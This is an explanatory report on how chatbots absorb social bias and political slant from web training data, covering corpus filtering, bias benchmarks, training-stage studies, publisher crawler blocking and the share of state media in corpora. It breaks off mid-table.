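# How chatbots inherit bias from web training data, and what filtering sources by reliability can and cannot do

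## From web pages to chatbot answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The probabilities come from a corpus, a collection of text that now often runs to trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web. The web contains encyclopaedia articles, court reports and repair manuals, but also racist jokes, party propaganda and invented cures, and a model that imitates the patterns of the whole corpus will imitate some of those as well.

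Developers can remove pages from the training data, change the proportions of what remains, train the finished model further on better answers, or control which sites a chatbot reads when it searches. What each measure can achieve depends on the stage between web page and answer at which it is applied.

### The route of one page

Suppose a regional newspaper reports a burglary. The suspect is a recent immigrant, the report names his country of origin, and every fact in it is correct.

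First, a crawler copies the page. Crawlers are programs that visit web addresses, save what they find and follow the links. Some AI companies run their own crawlers. Many also use Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes bulk copies of the web for anyone to download. Its August 2026 crawl took two weeks and contains 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026).

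Most companies don't disclose the next steps, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes its models together with their data and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute turned 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024, into a corpus. Software extracted the readable text from each page. Rules then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were very short, very long, or full of symbols or repetition, and everything not in English, but they would probably keep a newspaper report in English.

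The software next removed near-duplicates, since other sites often republish a news story with a different header and footer. It grouped these copies and kept only the one with the latest crawl date, so the surviving copy of the burglary report may be listed under the address of a site that only reprinted it. Anyone who later filtered the corpus by source would then be judging the wrong outlet.

| Stage in the making of Olmo 3 | Web documents left |
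|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one captured page in eighty reached the model. The last selection cut 9.7 billion pages to 3.15 billion, based on topic and a "quality" score. Pages scored higher the more they resembled chatbot conversations and patient answers to questions, but neither this score nor any other step in the pipeline tested whether a page was true. The team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best up to seven times.

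The web text then became part of a final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. General web pages made up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%. The mixes used for earlier models differed widely. According to published figures compiled in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), the training data for Google's BERT (2018) was 76% Wikipedia and 24% books, and that for OpenAI's GPT-3 was 82% web text and 16% books. Half the corpus for Google's PaLM was forum posts, social media and other conversation.

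The next stage is pretraining, in which the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to the token that comes next. Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that probability a little higher. The software minimises the average penalty, where the penalty for each token is −log p(next token | the tokens before it). If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The formula has no term for truth or fairness, so learning to predict a slander that many pages repeat lowers the penalty just as learning a multiplication table does. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this stage took about 44 days. Afterwards, the burglary report no longer exists in the model as a document. It has only shifted billions of weights very slightly, and those shifts are mixed with the shifts from every other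 page.

The Olmo team then ran a shorter training stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. They class more than half of this material as synthetic, meaning software generated or rewrote it. Some of the material is quiz questions derived from Reddit and Wikipedia, so a model can be trained on the same web text twice, first in its original wording and then as reworded by software.

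A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training turns it into a chatbot. Olmo 3 first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and finally practised on tasks while a scoring system graded its attempts. This post-training took nine days. Many developers hire people to write or rank the answers, but Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that these workers' managers and clients usually decide which values to favour.

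The burglary report can also reach a chatbot's answer through retrieval. When a user asks about crime in that town, the chatbot may search the web, fetch the report and add its text to the model's input along with the question. A reader can follow the link and check a retrieved page, but nobody can easily trace an opinion that comes from the model's weights back to the pages that shaped it.

### Bias and unreliability

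People use "bias" for at least three faults of a chatbot, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. Social bias is a systematic tendency to link a group of people with certain traits or to treat it differently, as when a model describes nurses as women and thieves as foreigners. Political slant is a lean towards one party's positions or vocabulary, and it can appear in answers that mention no social group. Gaps in coverage are harder to notice because they consist of missing information. A model trained on a thousand pages about Ohio for every page about Lagos will give thin or wrong answers about Lagos, even if nothing in its training text is hostile to the city.

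Unreliability is separate from bias. The burglary report is true, but if the newspaper names a suspect's origin only when he is foreign, thousands of such reports will teach a model to associate immigrants with burglary, a link the crime figures may not support. Removing every false page from the corpus would leave these reports in. Errors that involve no prejudice, such as the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, would likewise remain if only the prejudiced pages were removed.

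A source's reliability rating also doesn't establish whether a particular claim is true. It describes an outlet's habits, such as whether it corrects errors and names its authors, and a good rating gives a reader reason to expect that the next claim is true. In a hypothetical example, a newspaper gets 98 of every 100 claims right and a hoax site gets 40 right. Dropping the hoax site removes 60 false claims per hundred, along with 40 true ones. If the newspaper publishes fifty times as much, it still contributes 100 false claims for every 60 that came from the hoax site. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any large outlet with a small error rate. Rating sources remains attractive because an outlet needs to be judged only occasionally, while each claim has to be checked separately.

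### How a bias score works

Two English-language test sets from 2020, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, have become standard tools for measuring social bias. Both compare sentences that differ in the stereotype they express. An invented pair in the style of CrowS-Pairs would be "My neighbour is Roma, so I lock up my bicycle" and "My neighbour is Swedish, so I lock up my bicycle". The researcher has the model compute how probable each sentence is and notes which comes out ahead. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence wins:

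bias score = 100 × (pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is likelier) ÷ (all pairs)

A score of 50% means no overall preference. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 sentence pairs, so a model that assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability in 905 of them scores 60%.

"Swedish" may be a more common word than "Roma", which would raise the probability of the whole sentence for reasons unrelated to the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs avoids this problem by scoring only the words that the two sentences share. It hides these words one at a time ("neighbour", "lock", "bicycle"), keeps the group's name visible, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives the shared words. The procedure suits models like BERT, which fill in blanks. For models that predict the next token, researchers usually compare the probabilities of the full sentences.

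StereoSet adds a third option that makes no sense in the context. A model that guesses at random would score 50% on stereotypes, the same as an unbiased model. The senseless option makes it possible to detect random guessing, because a working model should rank that option below the other two.

These scores are easy to over-interpret. A model with a strong prejudice against one group and a reversed prejudice about another can score 50% because the two cancel out. The scores also ignore margins, so a pair that the model splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one it splits 99 to 1. Companies seldom release the probabilities their chatbots assign to sentences, so outside researchers have to question the chatbots and count their answers instead.

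### What an audit of C4 found

The best-documented corpus of the early years is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) later examined it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Filtering had cut 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. The largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those texts were probably machine-translated. The top 25 sites also included Wikipedia, The New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, Al Jazeera, scientific publishers and a site for stock-market tips. US military websites contributed 34 million tokens.

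The corpus covered countries and dialects unevenly. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, though each has tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent a server in Virginia. A blocklist of "bad" words widened the gap between dialects by removing 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in the English the classifier associates with white Americans. African American English made up 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus.

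Dodge and colleagues also tried to connect the text with a model's behaviour. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model whose training included C4, 294,000 questions about pairs of people from 15 ethnic groups. One question describes an Arab woman and a Jewish woman who are taking classes together, then asks, "Who was a bad driver?" The description doesn't give the answer, so a fair model would choose each woman equally often. A matching question asks about a good quality instead, to guard against a model that always names the same group. UnifiedQA tended to choose Jewish people for good qualities and Arabs for bad ones, and the two groups were among the most polarised of the 15.

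The corpus showed the same tilt. In paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in the corpus's New York Times articles and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera. So the choice of outlets changes the associations in a corpus, and a reputable newspaper can contain much of the tilt. The evidence about causes is weaker. Dodge and colleagues did not train a second model on altered text to see whether the answers would change, and the negative words near "Arab" may partly reflect years of war reporting rather than anyone's opinion of Arabs.

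Later work on C4 examined what kinds of sites it contained. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis that found material tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories in the corpus. That finding doesn't establish how much the material affected models trained on C4, which would depend on its share of the tokens and on later training.

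### How little developers disclose

An audit of this kind requires a public corpus, and those of leading chatbots are not public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. These included whether a company disclosed its five largest sources of public data, the name of its crawler and the mix of subjects in its data. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from the index itself, since many of the 100 points changed between the two editions, but some companies had also stopped publishing information. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

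European Union law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data by the time a model goes on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10% of all domains scraped; small and medium-sized firms may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. With a complete list, outsiders could analyze a current chatbot's training data in some of the ways Dodge and colleagues analyzed C4, but they could not tell from it which pages survived the filters or how often the model was trained on them.

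Compliance is patchy so far. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that even the existing summaries are very hard to find. It found those of Google, Anthropic and Mistral more or less by accident. The lab's running list of models without a discoverable summary, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some of these summaries may exist on pages the lab has not found.

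### Which news sites turn crawlers away

Publishers have some say over what enters a crawl. Since 1994, website owners have been able to place a plain text file named robots.txt at the top level of their site. The file lists crawlers by name and states which parts of the site each may visit. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of OpenAI's training data can disallow every page for OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and can do the same for Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Compliance is voluntary, and some crawlers have ignored the file.

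If reputable publishers put up the notice and hoax sites do not, the text that remains for AI companies will get worse. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested whether reputable sites do put it up more often. They took 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades outlets for accuracy and political lean, and checked their robots.txt files for the names of 63 AI crawlers and related services. In May 2025, among the sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones had a rule barring at least one AI crawler from the entire site, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. For CCBot the figures were 48.3% and 3.1%. The gap has grown since September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, when 23% of the reputable sites had such a rule. Four months later half of them did. The share of misinformation sites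 with such a rule rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period.

Publishers follow the news about crawlers. In July 2024, a month after reports that the search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had allowed its crawler partial access withdrew that access.

Popularity does not explain the whole difference, although among the most visited sites the blockers in both groups have similar rankings. Some sites do more than post a notice in robots.txt, and their servers refuse to send a page when the request carries a crawler's name. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot, while 18.0% and 10.2% refused Anthropic-AI. The two kinds of site therefore differ much less in server blocking than in their robots.txt files.

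The comparison between the two groups mixes reliability with political slant. To count as reputable, a site needed high marks for accuracy and a label either in or near the political centre or for sound science. An accurate but strongly partisan magazine therefore appears in neither group. The comparison also covers mainly English-language outlets.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had reported a similar gap a year earlier. Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, checked whether the 500 news sites with the most engagement blocked any of seven crawlers. They found that 67% of the high-rated sites blocked at least one, compared with 9% of the low-rated sites. The low-rated group had only 23 sites, so the 9% represents two sites. NewsGuard licenses its ratings to AI companies, as the article discloses, so it has a commercial interest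 in the conclusion that chatbots are short of good sources. The academic figures, which use a larger sample and another organisation's ratings, confirm that the gap exists.

They do not confirm NewsGuard's further claim that the gap helps explain why chatbots repeat falsehoods. Nobody outside the companies can see which sites ended up in their training corpora, and a newspaper that blocks crawlers may be in them anyway. Many publishers block crawlers to sell licences, and a company that licenses an archive doesn't need a crawler to get it. A blocking rule added in 2023 also doesn't remove a page that Common Crawl saved in 2019. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press account of an investigation by The Atlantic, reports that Common Crawl's archives hold millions of paywalled articles.

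The notices probably have more effect on recent events, for which no old copies exist, and on retrieval. Publishers can set separate rules for crawlers that gather training text and crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question. By May 2025, 45% of the reputable sites disallowed ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses for the second purpose. A chatbot that obeys the notice has to answer from other sites that it can open.

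## How a model learns prejudice from patterns of words

During pretraining, a page that passes the crawler rules and the filters can affect a model only through the penalty on each predicted token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A small calculation shows why this penalty pushes a model towards whatever the corpus implies about nurses, immigrants or taxes.

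### Why the best prediction repeats the corpus

Suppose the words "the nurse said that" occur 100 times in a corpus, and the next word is "she" 90 times and "he" 10 times. A model gives "she" the probability q and "he" the remaining 1 − q. Its average penalty over the 100 cases, in natural logarithms, is

L(q) = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

If the model gives "she" a probability q of 0.5, the average penalty is 0.69. At q = 0.99 it is 0.47, because each of the ten cases of "he" now carries a penalty of 4.6. The average is lowest, at 0.33, when q = 0.9, where the slope −0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q) equals zero. For any proportion and any number of possible next words, the best prediction matches the frequencies in the corpus. Giving male and female nurses even odds would roughly double the lowest average penalty, and the training software changes the model's weights to remove that excess.

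Whether 0.9 amounts to a prejudice depends on facts outside the corpus, which do not affect the training penalty. If nine in ten nurses are women, the model has learned something true about the profession, but if only six in ten are, it has learned an exaggeration from the corpus.

The imbalance can grow when the model writes, because separate software picks each word from the model's list of probabilities. Suppose the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" 0.1 as the pronoun for a nurse. If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it writes "she" about 90 times in 100. If it always picks the most likely word, it writes "she" every time. A setting called temperature can produce results between these two. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the probability of "she" to 0.81 ÷ (0.81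 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

### Counting which words occur together

Few phrases occur 100 times in the same form. A model has to generalise from thousands of passages that mention nurses in different sentences, so researchers need a measure of how closely two words go together across a whole corpus. The usual one is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log2 [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y)) ]

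Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contains both. The product p(x) p(y) is the share that would contain both by chance. A PMI of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often.

In an invented corpus of a million passages, "nurse" occurs in 1,000, "she" in 50,000 and "he" in 100,000. By chance, "nurse" and "she" would share 50 passages, but they share 150, which is three times as many, and log2 3 is 1.58. "Nurse" and "he" would share 100 by chance but share only 60, which gives log2 0.6, or −0.74. The difference between the two values is 2.32, or log2 5, so relative to chance, "nurse" appears with "she" five times as often as with "he". The ratio of the raw counts, 150 to 60, is only 2.5 because it doesn't adjust for "he" being twice as common as "she" in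 this corpus.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often words occur together than chance would predict, regardless of what the passage means. An article that attacks a stereotype has to name it, so it adds to the same count as an article that repeats it. A language model also uses word order and can in principle tell the two apart, but each refutation in its training data still exposes it to the stereotype again.

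Learning to predict text is enough to build patterns from that text into a model's inner workings. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës, totalling about 7.6 million tokens. They fed it 665 short prompts such as "His wife" and searched its internal activity for features that respond to one of 11 themes, including marriage, class and duty. The most stable features concerned gender and kinship, and 74 features responded mainly to male gender, although nobody had labelled the novels by theme. However, the researchers had picked the 11 themes with these novels in mind, and their search could not find themes outside that list.

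### When bias appears during pretraining

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of how social bias enters a model. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most belong to two open families, Olmo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3, in sizes from 1 to 13 billion weights) and Pythia (an older family trained on a public corpus called The Pile). They used two tests, a revised English version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 pairs and a set of 2,106 items from StereoSet. They divided each sentence's log-probability by the sentence's length so that longer sentences would not score lower merely for being long.

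The bias scores of the smallest Olmo 2 model on CrowS-Pairs developed like this:

| Olmo 2 1B | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (step 0) | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| Step 10,000 | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| Step 130,000 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining (step 1,907,359) | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% | 43.2% |
| Finished chat version | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

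The score rose 13.6 points in total, 12 of them in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. By step 10,000, when the model had been trained on 21 billion of its 4 trillion tokens, the score had risen almost nine points. From step 130,000 onwards, the score ranged between 57% and 61%. The larger Olmo 2 models and Pythia showed the same pattern.

In the untrained row, a model with random weights preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the religion pairs, far below the 50% that would indicate no bias. Since this model has learned nothing about religion, part of the score must come from the test itself. An untrained model treats all tokens as about equally likely, so it probably favours whichever sentence splits into fewer tokens for its length. Training raised the religion score by about 23 points to 44.1%, although that final score alone would suggest a mild prejudice in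 reverse. For these categories, the change during training is a better guide to what the model learned than the distance from 50%.

Bias rose together with general language skill. In LAMBADA, one of the skill tests, a model predicts the last word of a passage from a story. Across 40 pretraining checkpoints, LAMBADA results and CrowS-Pairs bias scores had a correlation of 0.90. That alone proves little, since any two quantities that climb early and then flatten will correlate.

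The counts from the corpus are stronger evidence. One StereoSet-style pair consists of the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". Yahia and colleagues took a large sample of the training text and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" and "lazy" minus the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent", counting two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. They did the same for the other items and tested whether a larger gap in the corpus went with a stronger preference in the model, after correcting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no relation at step 0. From step 2,000 onwards, the relation was positive and statistically significant on both tests and in both model families. In Olmo 2, it persisted through post-training.

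A model that starts from random weights has no information about Italians except its training text, so its associations with them almost certainly come from that text. The correlation does not show how far the score would fall if someone removed particular pages. Finding that out requires editing the corpus and retraining the model.

### Ten seeds and 25 recipes

Yahia and colleagues could estimate how much of a bias score is due to chance because they compared ten Pythia models that shared a corpus and differed only in the seed. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices, and in pretraining it fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The models, each with 410 million weights, had final scores of 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs, which is close to neutral, and 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet, which indicates bias in all ten.

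Scores on single categories varied far more. On physical appearance, the ten models ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. That category has only 72 pairs, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores is just 14 pairs. A company that compared two models on it could easily report an improvement that came only from a different seed. It also couldn't pick a good seed in advance, because the seed closest to 50% on one test was not the closest on the other.

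The next comparison varied the training data. Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models that researchers in the DataDecide project had trained with the same settings on corpora assembled in different ways. Each model had a billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens. All 25 scored above 50% on both tests, ranging from 52.00% to 59.75% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.35% to 63.68% on StereoSet.

Removing Reddit from a corpus called Dolma 1.7, a plausible remedy, barely changed the CrowS-Pairs score, which went from 56.17% to 56.29%. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, while race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Mixing corpora had unexpected effects. A model trained on one quarter Dolma 1.7 and three quarters DCLM-Baseline, another web corpus, scored 63.49% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on Dolma alone (60.97%) or DCLM alone (61.92%).

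One quality filter ranks documents with a classifier and keeps the top tenth. It raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points, from 56.05% to 59.75%, on a web corpus called Falcon+CC, and lowered it by 1.85 points on DCLM-Baseline. These results are too noisy to show that the filter's effect reverses from one corpus to the other. The 95% confidence intervals before and after filtering overlap for each corpus, each recipe has only one model, and the ten Pythia models differed by up to 3.94 points with no change of data. On StereoSet, the filter raised the score for both corpora, by 2.00 and 1.00 points. Together, the results give no reason to expect that a quality filter will also reduce bias.

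Selecting pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores text for educational value, had a larger effect. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.15% for DCLM-Baseline as a whole to 55.40% for the top 10% of pages and 52.00% for the top 3%, a drop well beyond the spread between seeds. The StereoSet score fell less, from 61.92% to 59.97%. This may be because pages that resemble textbooks contain fewer remarks about groups of people. The stricter filter also discards 97% of the corpus.

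### What post-training left in place

The finished chat version of Olmo 2 has the same overall score as the pretrained model, but post-training might still have replaced old associations with new ones. The example answers used in post-training contain associations of their own. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) counted gendered mentions of 15 occupations in the examples for Olmo 3 and found that the mentions were predominantly male for most of the occupations.

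To look inside the models, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that a layer of the model computes for one token. The method needs three runs on the same pair of sentences. The clean run is ordinary reading. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the word that names the group, "Italy" in the example above, which weakens the cue for the stereotype. The patched run repeats the corrupted one but puts back a single clean activation, at one token and one layer. If the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence returns, that activation carried the cue. The measure is

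recovery = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the average gap in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and its counterpart. For gender in the pretrained Olmo 2, the clean gap was 0.241 and the corrupted gap 0.145. Putting back the activation of the group's name in the first layer raised the gap to about 0.212, a recovery of 0.70. In the chat version the recovery at the same place was 0.69.

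They then put an activation from the pretrained model into the corrupted run of its chat version, and the reverse, for Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. If post-training had rewritten how a model represents Italians or women, the other model's activation should have worked worse than its own. At the group's name in the first layer, the recovery differed by at most 0.024. The strength of the preference changed somewhat more. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in Olmo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2, though the fall was within the margin of error. For race, it fell by 2% to 4% in all three, too little to distinguish from no change.

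The clean and corrupted figures also suggest a weakness in the test. Adding noise to the group's name removed only about 40% of the gap. Some of the rest may come from traces of the name that survive the noise, but some probably reflects only the frequency of words such as "lazy" and "diligent".

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies have to act during pretraining. Their timing data support that, but the advice is hard to follow, since most of the corpus changes in their 25 recipes barely affected the scores. The evidence is also limited. The largest model had 13 billion weights, the patched ones had 1 to 1.5 billion, and all the tests were in English. Nearly all the results come from comparing sentence probabilities. The researchers also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question. The scores are therefore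 weak evidence of how often a chatbot would tell a user something prejudiced, and a chatbot can answer politely while the associations remain in its weights.

### Political slant

Political opinions are harder to trace than stereotypes about nurses, because no single pair of words expresses a view on taxation. The early approach was to train a model on partisan text and check whether its answers changed. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the training of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of roughly equal size. Three came from news sites and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. They first removed probable hate speech to avoid creating hateful models. After the training, they gave the models the political compass test, which uses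 responses to 62 statements to place a respondent between −10 and 10 on a social and an economic scale, with conservative and right-wing positions at the positive ends.

Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's shifts on that scale averaged 1.60 points after Reddit text and 0.64 after news. More partisan text and more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes.

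Feng and colleagues changed the training text themselves, so their result shows causation rather than just correlation. However, it concerns extra training on top of an existing model, and the political compass test has well-known faults, including vague statements. The slant also carried over when they turned the models into misinformation detectors. Models trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, while models trained on right-leaning text did the opposite.

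Later researchers studied the training data directly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took random samples from five open datasets and used all of a sixth, smaller one, which gave them between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents per dataset. They used two language models to label every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

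| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining, Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (later pretraining stage, Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining, Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining, Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (post-training, Olmo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers (post-training, Olmo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

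About 94% of the documents in the pretraining corpora had no clear leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by the widest margin in the post-training data.

The labels are imperfect. On a test set of news articles, the labelling models caught 75% of right-leaning pieces but only 59% of left-leaning ones, which would make the true leftward imbalance larger than measured. They also labelled 14% of neutral articles as political. Most documents in a web corpus are neutral, so even a far lower error rate could account for a good part of the 5% or 6% labelled political. Ceron and colleagues also sorted news articles by the known leaning of the outlet, and the three web-based pretraining sets again tilted left, which supports the direction of the finding.

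The study compared text with behaviour by scoring documents and models on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. To score the models, it used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and collected 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and repeating the question. A corpus's stance on an issue is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data was 0.88. For Olmo 3 and its training data, Dolma 3, the correlation was already 0.92 after pretraining, so post-training did not create the match. However, each correlation is based on only eight issues, and Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant.

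The stances expressed in the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model's stances correlate at 0.88 with those in its own corpus, they must also correlate at no less than 0.71 with those in a second corpus that matches the first at 0.96. A high correlation with a corpus therefore doesn't show that the model learned its stances from that corpus. Ceron and colleagues call their result associative, and don't argue that a corpus should contain equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text.

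*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, for which political scientists had already surveyed the public. The researchers searched five open corpora for documents about each case, had a language model rate how far each document supported the Court's decision, and put the survey questions to eight chat models. The answers of two Olmo models correlated with the views in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.63 and 0.57. Most models' answers showed no significant correlation with the surveyed public's opinions, so web text was a poor substitute for a poll. GPT-4o's answers also correlated significantly with the views in Dolma, although OpenAI keeps its training data secret. Its corpus probably resembles Dolma, but something else may pull different models towards the same views.

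*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) points to post-training, rather than the corpus, as a source of bias. Bladon and Bent described invented incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked seven pretrained models and their chat versions which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven pretrained models were close to neutral. The clearest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its pretrained version showed no significant preference for or against China, even though Bladon and Bent describe its training text as mainly Chinese. The chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its maker's country or region, though with so few families this could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China.

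This finding is compatible with the others if the kind of opinion matters. The web contains millions of pages that argue about welfare or migration but few that judge an imaginary border incident, so a pretrained model has much more to copy in the first case. The method also matters because Bladon and Bent forced a choice between two answers, and they accept that a pretrained model may have a preference that such a question does not reveal.

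## How state-controlled media reach chatbot answers

A government can influence a chatbot without controlling the company that makes it. If state news outlets publish many articles and make them free to read, crawlers copy them into training data along with other web pages, and companies abroad train models on them. Researchers have traced this bias further than any other, from crawled pages to the answers of commercial chatbots.

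State media are news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. The term covers both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and controlled outlets such as Russia's RT, whose editorial line the government sets.

### How much of the web comes from state media

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted state media pages in two open corpora made from Common Crawl. FineWeb contains English pages from 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb-2 contains pages in other languages from 2013 to 2024. The researchers identified outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that grades each outlet's independence, and extracted every page from the outlets' websites. Their collection, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Crawlers often save the same page several times, and counting each web address once leaves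 58 million articles.

State media are a tiny part of the English-language web. They supplied 0.36% of FineWeb's pages in 2013, about 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. But the share of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%, mostly in two jumps. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones held steady. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell sharply as publishers opted out of crawling, while the number of controlled pages changed far less.

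Multiplying the two shares shows that controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013, 0.38% in early 2017 and 0.18% in 2025. Independent state media fell from 0.22% in 2013 to about 0.01% in 2025. The main change since 2017 is that the independent broadcasters have almost disappeared from the crawl, so the 93% figure does not mean that the crawl is full of propaganda.

Some of the rise also comes from reclassification. Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 grades to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. The United States has 15.7 million English pages in the collection, more than any other country, and 58.3% of them now count as controlled. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

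In some smaller languages, state media supply far more of the available text:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
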